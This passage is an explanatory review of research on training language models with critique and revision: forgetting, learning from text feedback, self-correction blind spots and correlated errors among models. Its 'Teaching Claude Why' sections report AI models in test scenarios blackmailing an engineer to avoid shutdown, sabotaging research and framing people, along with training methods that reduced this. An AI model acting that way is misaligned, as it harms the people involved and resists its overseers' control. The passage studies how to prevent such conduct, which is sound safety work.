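The single batch may have failed because a model that trains repeatedly on a limited number of samples, often at a high learning rate, can learn their particular wording. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that correct answers sampled from a model are the closest possible targets to it, but their proof concerns the whole distribution of correct answers. Chen and colleagues also report that the relation between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so it is better treated as a tendency.

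A mathematical model from March 2026 shows how fine-tuning can erase an ability that nothing in the new data contradicts. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) divide a model's output into an old behaviour with weight β and a new one with weight 1 − β. If the two never produce the same text, the loss on new data is, apart from a constant,

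log(1/(1 − β)) + KL(new data ‖ the model's version of the new behaviour).

The first term shrinks as β falls, so the loss is lowest when the old behaviour has disappeared, even if the model had learned it perfectly. If a share λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the loss is lowest at β = λ. In Constitutional AI, ordinary helpful answers made up 27% of the training set and served a similar purpose.

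This model leaves out prompts, so it doesn't capture how a real model can learn to answer one kind of question differently and still answer the others as before. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour, but their reinforcement learning goal includes that behaviour, while their fine-tuning uses only new data. The proof does not cover Chen and colleagues' finding that GRPO usually caused little forgetting even without a term that holds the model near its starting point.

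On-policy training can also be very slow when the best answer is improbable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a learner that chooses among K options, the best of which starts with a small probability x. If the learner draws new samples before every update, it first moves towards options that are likely but not the best, and needs at least on the order of x^−(K−1) updates to recover. If it keeps the same sampling distribution for about 1/x updates at a time, it needs only about (1/x) log(1/x) updates. With three options and x = 0.01, and ignoring constants, these come to roughly 10,000 and 460 updates.

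The analysis by Wang and colleagues assumes unlimited samples, so even a very rare answer always appears in the data. In practice samples are limited, so an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts would probably be missing, and a developer would need something like revision to supply it. The theory and the experiments favour a compromise in which developers keep using one set of revisions until the model has learned from it, then make a new set with the updated model.

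### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has published unusually direct evidence of what a rewriting step adds to training data. In 2025, its researchers reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly when acting as agents in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour in its Claude models.

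They believe the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, whereas in the scenarios it could read and send emails. They measured progress with three kinds of "honeypot", a scenario that gives the model a chance to pursue its assigned goal unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average.

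They first tried training Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 transcripts and used a language model to filter out any in which the assistant took the unethical option. Training on the remaining transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though they all showed correct behaviour. Filtering with a preference model's scores worked even less well.

The researchers then sampled answers with extra text in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message, and removed that text before training. The most effective text described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, argues against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans. Training on answers sampled with this text lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

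The transcripts suggest why the prompt mattered. In one written without it, an assistant that assesses boat damage has the chance to sabotage a competing system. It writes at length about its goals and the competitor's failings, then says briefly that it will not sabotage the system. In another, written with the prompt, an assistant explains that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. Both assistants behave correctly, but only the second gives much attention to its ethical obligations.

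These results show that a model can often produce the right action but rarely the right explanation for it. Sonnet 4 already behaved acceptably in 78% of the test cases, so correct actions were easy to find by filtering its answers. But a filter that checks only the action keeps the model's usual mix of explanations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for an action is more effective than teaching the action alone. The prompted answers may also have differed in other ways, and the prompt named qualities close to those the tests measure, such as deference to human decisions.

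### The difficult advice data

Training on scenarios that resemble the test may improve the test result without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on such scenarios. But in situations very different from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a different dataset, which they call "difficult advice". In these conversations the user faces the ethical dilemma, and Claude only gives advice. They made the data in six steps:

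1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, into small sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Sample an answer with an added system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
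6. Have Claude review the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and rewrite the answer to follow it as closely as possible.

In a randomly chosen example, a security specialist at a power grid operator wants to let automated defences act faster during cyberattacks. Staff must currently approve any measure that affects more than 10% of the network, and he asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to choose a number because the decision requires knowledge of the grid and belongs to several groups. It asks what caused an earlier accidental blackout, suggests different limits for reversible and irreversible measures, and proposes ways to speed up human approval.

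The table shows the share of misaligned acts after training Sonnet 4 on different data.

| Training data | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered for correct behaviour | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, best added prompt | about 3% |
| The same with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
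| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The difficult advice data worked as well as a honeypot dataset 28 times its size. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Leaving out the prompt improvement step made no clear difference, since 2% was within the margin of error, but leaving out the final rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit.

### What the rewrite added

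In the version without step 6, Claude wrote the answers under the system prompt from step 5, which, according to the appendix, already contained a relevant part of the constitution, on being safe. Training on these answers was therefore context distillation, and it lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. In step 6, a new instance of Claude saw the prompt, the answer and the relevant section, then rewrote the answer. Training on the rewritten answers lowered the rate to about 1%, so the rewrite added something that the step 5 system prompt had not.

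A different prompt might still have done the same. On the honeypot scenarios, one had produced a rate of about 3% without rewriting. The instructions for rewriting were also more demanding than those for drafting, so part of the benefit may have come from the instructions rather than from working on an existing answer. Separating the two would require putting the rewriting instructions into the drafting prompt. A second control would draw two answers from that prompt and keep the better one, which uses about as much computation as a draft and a rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could perhaps combine steps 5 and 6.

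The result also seems to conflict with *Reflect*, where drafting with the principles in view produced most of the improvement and revision added little. But *Reflect* measured whether answers followed the principles demonstrated in the training data, whereas Anthropic trained a model to give advice in chats and then tested how it acted as an agent. Revisions that barely change an answer's compliance score might still affect what the model learns to do in other settings, although neither experiment tested this.

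The evidence for the rewrite comes from one laboratory, one model and three types of scenario. The advice data were also less independent of the test than they appear, because, according to the appendix, the pipeline began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers do not report how much the rewrites changed the answers or how probable the new versions were for Sonnet 4, so the effect could come from small additions or from entirely new answers.

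Anthropic also used rewriting to prepare documents for training. Claude wrote documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, a new instance rewrote each one, and a scoring step removed poor ones. Training on a large set of these documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, but Anthropic did not test the rewriting step on its own. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents and of better chat examples lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for developers who use revised answers as a starting point for reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues intended in 2022.

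### Why practice at revising barely improves first answers

Anthropic built its dataset before training, whereas Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, generate revisions during training. Llama 3.1 8B answers a prompt, the much larger Qwen3-235B criticises the answer, and Llama revises it. They aim to improve Llama's first answer, because the feedback will not be available when people use the model.

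Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards both the first answer and the revision does not train the model to give the revised answer to the prompt alone. Rewarding a good revision raises its probability given the prompt, the draft and the critique. The first answer has its own reward, which is as sparse as it would be without any feedback.

Training on both turns with GRPO taught Llama to use criticism, but not to avoid the mistakes in its first answers. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the trained model solved 63.6% of the puzzles on its second attempt, with feedback. It solved only 35.2% on its first attempt, compared with 37.3% after training on first answers alone.

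### The importance ratio

Song and colleagues solve this problem by using the revision to update the model's response to the original prompt. Let x₀ be the prompt, x₁ the prompt together with the draft and the critique, and y₁ the revision. In principle, a developer can use revisions to estimate exactly how well the model does without feedback, by weighting each one by the importance ratio

π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁).

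This weight is the inverse of the ratio w from the previous section. The weighted average reward of the revisions equals the average reward of first answers, provided the reviser can produce every answer the model might give. The corresponding update is also correct on average.

But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so its variance can grow quickly with length. Each token's ratio averages 1 over the reviser's choices. If its variance is only 0.01 and tokens are independent, the average squared ratio for an answer is 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens, which is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. A few revisions with very large ratios would then determine most of the update, and most revisions would contribute almost nothing. In the experiments, the average log ratio on AIME competition problems had a magnitude of 142 per answer, although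 it was only 0.13 per token. The two probabilities of a typical revision therefore differed by a factor of about 10⁶², though copying from the draft probably explains part of this.

The team tried limiting the ratio to a narrow range, but training was still unstable, so they dropped it. Their update is the average of

A(y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀),

where ∇ denotes the gradient and A is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If A were simply 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, this would be supervised fine-tuning on the correct revisions. The researchers also tried that version, and it did worse, because it learns nothing from failed revisions.

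Subtracting the first answers' average reward also means the model can learn from groups in which every revision is correct. GRPO would normally subtract the revisions' own average. If 95% of revisions are correct, then in 66% of groups of eight all of them are, and the difference is zero for each one. The model would get no update from those groups, even if its first answers were usually wrong.

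Song and colleagues say that dropping the ratio adds a mild bias but greatly reduces variance. For improbable targets, the effect is more fundamental, because it determines whether the model learns much from them. If a revision is 100,000 times more probable with feedback than without it, its exact weight is 1/100,000, and the model would learn almost nothing from it. With the ratio, an answer has only as much influence as it would if the developer had sampled from the prompt alone, and revision is useful because it escapes that limit. Without the ratio, an improbable revision counts as much as any other with the same reward.

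### Results of learning from text feedback

Song and colleagues tested a second method, which trains the model to predict the critique of its own draft. A failed draft then gives the model many tokens to learn from instead of a single reward of zero. They added each method to ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns. The table shows the quality of first answers, written without feedback. In the last two rows, a language model scored stories and a wider range of writing out of 10.

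| Task | Before training | GRPO, first answers only | GRPO, both turns | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
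| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Training on both turns with GRPO worked about as well as training on first answers alone, except on Binary Matrix, where the model has to find each cell's distance to the nearest zero. On that task the model scored 95.0% instead of 12.5%, so practice at revising can sometimes improve first answers. The two new methods beat GRPO on every task. Their advantage was largest on the logic puzzles and stories and much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training data.

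Feedback can help a model that never samples the right kind of answer. In Shortest Path, for example, the model must find a route through a grid or report that none exists. With ordinary GRPO on first answers, Llama ended up reporting that there was no route for every grid. With feedback, it received corrections that included real routes and learned to find them on its first attempt.

But some of the critiques gave away the solution. One listed every square on the correct path, and another gave the result of a sum that Llama had got wrong. Training with GRPO included no such help, so part of the improvement comes from a much larger model's knowledge. Learning from revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced the critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct. Self-Distillation Zero did well with that kind of signal, but on problems that its model already solved about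 half the time.

The benchmarks all test the trained skills or closely related ones, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. The current model writes the drafts and revisions throughout training, which should limit forgetting because the targets change along with the model, as they did when Chen and colleagues sampled new answers for every pass.

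## Faults that AI revisers fail to notice

To remove a fault, a reviser has to notice it, identify what is wrong and write something better. If a model notices 80% of the faults in a set of drafts, correctly describes 70% of those and repairs 90% of the ones it describes correctly, it removes only about half of all the faults. Further rounds may fix faults that the model described or repaired badly, but they are unlikely to fix faults it never notices. Those faults make up much of the invisible share b in the formula for repeated revision.

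### Flaws that models recognise but do not describe

In June 2022, six months before Constitutional AI appeared, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned models of five sizes to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary has a flaw, write a critique and rewrite the summary, and then compared these abilities. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Each model learned all of these tasks, so a flaw it could detect when judging a summary should also have been detectable when it wrote a critique.

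To put the abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to each question. They then measured the quality of the answer chosen in each of these ways:

- **Generating:** pick one of the two at random.
- **Judging:** pick the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Criticising:** have the model criticise both answers and a person assess the critiques, then pick the answer with the less serious flaw.

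The models picked better summaries by judging them than by criticising them, so they seemed to recognise flaws that their critiques left out. This gap was about the same at every model size. Judging also worked better on a logic puzzle, but criticising worked better on addition and on a reading test, where a critique only has to identify a wrong digit or a wrong answer and give the right one.

Part of the gap between judging and critiquing summaries may come from cues other than the flaws themselves. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could use a labeller's writing style to predict that a summary is flawed, if that labeller's summaries often are. However, the model was better at judging even though a person checked only its critiques, which let it gain by trying out uncertain objections.

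The people who assessed the summaries missed flaws too. They found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could see eight model-written critiques. The researchers also asked some labellers to write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other labellers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques.

A critique also has to be good to help with revision. The larger models improved more with a critique than without one only when the researchers sampled several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. Sampling several rewrites made without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work even better. The large models in Constitutional AI also revised about as well without critiques as with them, and their critiques were often inaccurate.

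### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error in its own answer that it would easily correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by putting the same error in both places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, the software begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply.

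Tsui measured how often the model reached the correct answer in each case and defined

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally often in a user's text and in its own, and 1 means that it corrects only the user's errors.

The table shows average accuracy for 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. The last column shows accuracy when the software added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

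| Questions | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from another model's solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it answered correctly 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. The effect also appeared outside mathematics, where four of the open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and on tracking objects as people swap them.

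### Why the ability seems to be suppressed

A model that gives the right answer after a user's mistake must have the knowledge needed. The word "Wait" contains no information about the question, so it can't have supplied that knowledge. The model therefore could have corrected the error but made no attempt to.

Tsui traces this blind spot to fine-tuning data. In five common datasets for tuning assistants, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contain 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics and the tests were mostly mathematical, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of checking. If developers using critique and revision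 keep only the finished revision, the resulting targets have the same gap as ordinary tuning data, because they show neither the mistake nor its correction.

Another experiment changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Tsui took the activations for errors in the model's reply, subtracted those for the same errors in the user's message, and averaged the differences. Subtracting this average while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the change recovered only part of the model's ability to correct errors. "Wait" hardly changed the activations along this average difference, so it must work in some other way.

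These experiments don't show that the model had noticed the error and did not report it, because the model can ignore a wrong answer in the user's message and solve the problem again. Moving the error to the user's message also means that the model starts a new reply instead of continuing an old one. In critique and revision, the request for a critique already starts a new turn, which may remove much of the blind spot. A developer can also easily paste the draft into the user's message as somebody else's work.

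The blind spot covers only faults that the model can correct under better conditions. Most of the errors in the test came from outside the model, so it might never have made them. When Tsui took errors that small Llama and Qwen models had made and put them in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Another prompt might lead the models to correct more, so these figures are a lower bound on how many of their own errors they could catch, but the experiment gives no evidence that they could correct the rest. A model that lacks a fact, misunderstands a concept or applies a mistaken standard can miss the resulting fault wherever the draft appears.

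### A mathematical account of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) proposes that the blind spot arises when errors grow as a model writes. Petrova and Vejsiu represent the model's internal state at step t as a vector hₜ. The derivative Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ shows how a small disturbance at one step affects the next, and multiplying these derivatives over all T steps gives a matrix F for the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

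They make four assumptions:

- The derivatives have a bounded size.
- Each state is the previous state plus a differentiable function.
- The largest eigenvalue of F occurs only once.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model by a bounded amount at each update.

The last of these matters only for a separate result about training. The others are fairly mild, but they don't establish that a growing disturbance makes the model confident in its error and therefore unable to detect it. The claim depends on this step, which is simply asserted in the proof. A disturbance could just as well grow into an obvious contradiction. The proof also treats an error in the user's message as if it did not spread through the model's states, although the model has to process those words too.

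A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait". It claims that a word triggers self-correction if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, is greater than

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The proof derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be smaller than this value. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, which is where the theory places the blind spot, so any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range. They explain the success of "Wait" with an example in which ρ is 0.95, but under their theory a model with that value has no blind spot to remove.

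The paper's measurements are also inconsistent. It reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, the same figure that Tsui found for 14 others, but its separate rates for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The idea that errors compound during writing is reasonable, but the paper gives little reason to accept its explanation of the blind spot.

### Self-correction without outside information

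In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois had models answer questions, write feedback on their answers and answer again without outside help, for up to two rounds. They compared this with a version in which the software had the correct answer and ended the process as soon as the model gave it.

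| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | Stopping at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without help, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The size of the loss also depended on how the feedback prompt was worded. After one round, Llama 2's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 62% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58% with another.

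Even the gains in the last column came mostly from knowing which answers to leave alone, not from skill at correcting the wrong ones. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random option it had not yet tried, two rounds would have fixed half of its mistakes. That would have raised its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the measured 89.7%.

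A revision request can also improve answers simply by stating the task more clearly. Huang and colleagues repeated the test from *Self-Refine* in which a model must use a long list of concepts. With the original prompt, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer prompt for the first answer, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it. So the model could have avoided some of the faults in its original drafts if it had been given clearer instructions.

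Models also tend to overrate their own revisions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias, the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the text's true quality. Models translated sentences, criticised the translations and revised them up to ten times, keeping a revision only if they gave it a higher score. For translations from Yoruba, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a scale of 25, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. A graduate student who scored 50 examples from the start and end of the process found no measurable improvement.

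One source sentence says that mice that used to have diabetes no longer have it, but GPT-4's translation said that rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but neither corrected the claim about diabetes. The score GPT-4 gave the translation rose from −11 to 0, the score for a perfect translation, while the human score stayed at −11.

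The selection rule probably caused some of this inflation. If scores are noisy and a model keeps whichever version scores higher, the score tends to rise even when quality stays the same. Xu and colleagues found less bias with larger models and with accurate external feedback, which fits the results from the revised college essays, where the same model was both author and judge.

### What newer models do

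Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mostly lack the blind spot that Tsui measured. When its reply began with an error, Qwen3-235B reached the correct answer 32.8% of the time with reasoning off and 87.6% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the 32.8% to 85.6%. Some reasoning models had a slightly negative blind spot, meaning that they corrected errors in their own replies a little more often than errors in the user's message.

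These models check their work while they write, so they remove many faults before a reviser sees the draft. Another round of critique may find few of the remaining faults, even if the model is better at finding faults in general.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a study of three older models, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. Because each model faced a different set of errors, a low correction rate on its own errors doesn't prove that a model is a bad reviser. To compare revisers, developers would need to give them all the same drafts.

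Other recent results are more positive. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction, especially on complex tasks. The gains appear with and without outside resources, but are steadier with them. These results conflict with the findings of 2023, but a model can improve its final answer without noticing a mistake. It may instead solve the problem again with more computation, as the model in Self-Distillation Zero may have done. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) adds that success with outside feedback does not show that a model can recognise its mistakes on its own.

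### Whether a different model notices more

Copies of one model are not independent reviewers of each other's answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT answer school mathematics problems and debate their answers for two rounds, which used nine responses per problem and gave 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, with no debate, was more accurate, at 88.2%.

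Models from different developers share more weaknesses than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on another run by the company HuggingFace. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

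These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models err together, which also matters for revision. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on half of the questions that the drafter got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the drafter on 60% of those. The reviewer then approves 30% of the drafter's errors, corrects 50% and replaces the other 20% with different errors. It notices a problem in 70% of the wrong drafts but can repair only 50% of all wrong drafts.

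Choosing a reviser from a different company lowers agreement on errors only slightly. Models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their shared errors on HELM and 7 points more on the HuggingFace leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5 points. Developers would usually choose accurate models as revisers, and the errors of accurate models overlap most.

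*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity. The measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

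Kim and colleagues also examined what happens when a judge marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they passed errors they shared. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A weak reviser could damage a strong model's drafts in the same way.

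Two other studies show how often every model in a group fails on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models failed on the same 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only about one question in 33,000. Some questions are harder than others, and a few may have a wrong answer in the key, so not all of this overlap comes from similarities between the models.

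On the legal questions, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may explain part of the difference. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with 15 models some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. A panel of revisers would therefore often include one with good reason to disagree with a wrong draft, but the developer would need a source, such as the text of the law, to tell which reviser was right.

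### Errors of value

Nearly all of these tests use questions with a known answer. An error of fact conflicts with something outside the model, such as a date, a statute or the result of a calculation, and a reviser with the right source can find it. An error of value is a wrong judgement about what matters, and a draft can contain one even if every statement in it is true. For example, the draft may treat politeness as more important than a warning, or give one side of a moral dispute too little weight.

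If the reviser shares the mistaken standard that produced the draft, the draft will look correct to it. Prompting the model with "Wait" would only make it check the answer against that standard again, and moving the draft to the user's message wouldn't change the standard. A different model can help if its developer trained it with other priorities, but two models trained on similar human judgements may have the same priorities.

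The closest measurement comes from a third dataset in the study by Kim and colleagues. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with each other at about 0.65, so when one model rated a candidate higher than the researchers did, others usually did too.

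The correlation between the models' deviations does not prove that the models shared a mistaken standard. Each deviation is the model's rating minus the same human rating. If the person was unusually harsh about one résumé, every model appears too generous about it, and the deviations correlate even if the models have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, so when all of the models disagree with one person, we can't tell from the ratings alone who is wrong.

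A written principle gives the reviser a standard outside its own habits, but the reviser still has to interpret it. Suppose the principle is to be honest and kind, and a user asks how to stop her father from driving now that his eyesight is failing. The draft suggests hiding the keys and telling him that the car is at the garage. A model that applies "honest" only to its own statements will conclude in its critique that the draft follows the principle, because the model itself has not lied to anyone, and it may praise the plan as kind.

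The developer could add a rule against encouraging users to deceive people in their care, or a worked example. Either would fix this case, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. A longer text also gives the model more to misread, and principles can conflict. The father's safety may justify some pressure on him, and the words "honest" and "kind" don't specify how much.

Even a reviser that reads a principle correctly may be unable to explain a fault. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model might recognise a bad answer but not be able to say what is wrong with it. They add that critiques may not work well as a training signal when people's preferences differ, because someone could then object to any answer. For example, one reader may find a letter of condolence warm while another finds it intrusive, and revising it to suit the second reader would make it worse for the first.

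Developers can adapt the hidden-flaw test to find where a reviser misreads its principles. People who agree on what a principle means would write drafts that break it in known ways, along with similar drafts that follow it. If the reviser's critique misses a breach, the developer can point it out and ask for a revision. A good revision would then show that the model could fix the fault but had failed to notice or describe it. If the model still defends the draft, its standard differs from the one its developers intended.

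## Whether the trained model inherits the reviser's faults

The trained model can inherit a fault that the reviser left in from the draft, or one that the reviser added, such as a stock phrase. The reviser's wording can also pass on a trait that no reader would see in the text.

A short calculation covers the visible faults. Suppose that a share f of drafts contains a certain fault, and that the reviser removes it from a share d of those and adds it to a share a of the others. The share of targets with the fault is then

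t = f(1 − d) + (1 − f)a.

A model that learned the targets perfectly would, when sampled at temperature 1, show the fault as often as the targets do. If 30% of drafts have the fault and the reviser never notices or adds it, 30% of the targets will have it too, so a model trained on revisions of its own drafts would be no worse than before. If the reviser still misses the fault and also adds it to 20% of the sound drafts, the share of targets with the fault rises to 44%.

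When another model writes the drafts and revisions, the trained model could pick up faults that were rare in its own answers. This could have happened in Constitutional AI, where a tuned assistant drafted and revised the answers used to train a pretrained model.

Sampling settings also affect how often a fault appears. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, a fault in 60% of the targets may appear in nearly every answer, while a fault in 30% of them may almost vanish.

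### Faults that the reviser adds

A false critique can shape the training target even though the target doesn't include the critique itself. In the grocery example from Constitutional AI, a misplaced worry about young children led the reviser to remove the mention of the law. Training on that answer teaches a model to leave the law out without giving the reason for the omission.

Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reports a more serious case from a replication of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the original study used. Zhang first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic's data, criticised each answer under a randomly drawn principle and revised it. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of these revisions. In the second phase, the model answered each harmful question twice and GPT-4o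 chose the less harmful answer. Zhang then trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

The table compares the instruction-tuned model with the final model. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Measure | Before | After both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
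| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. This may be because the model was fine-tuned only on single answers to harmful questions, as Zhang describes, without the ordinary helpful answers that Constitutional AI mixed in. Zhang instead suggests that the model became less helpful because it declined some toxic questions, but MT-Bench tests ordinary conversation.

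The final model also got stuck at the end of some answers, repeating offers of further help and "Have a great day! :)". Zhang found that many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and concluded that the model had learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences. If so, training amplified a small fault that the reviser introduced. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not train a second model without those revisions, and DPO may have contributed. Zhang also argues that larger models avoid this problem, but results from a single small model can't establish that.

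Zhang later tried to fix the problem in a Stanford student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove repeated sentences and emojis before each phase, with instructions to keep the meaning and any refusal. Training ran smoothly, but the project did not measure repetition, safety or helpfulness in the finished model, so it is unknown whether the cleaning worked.

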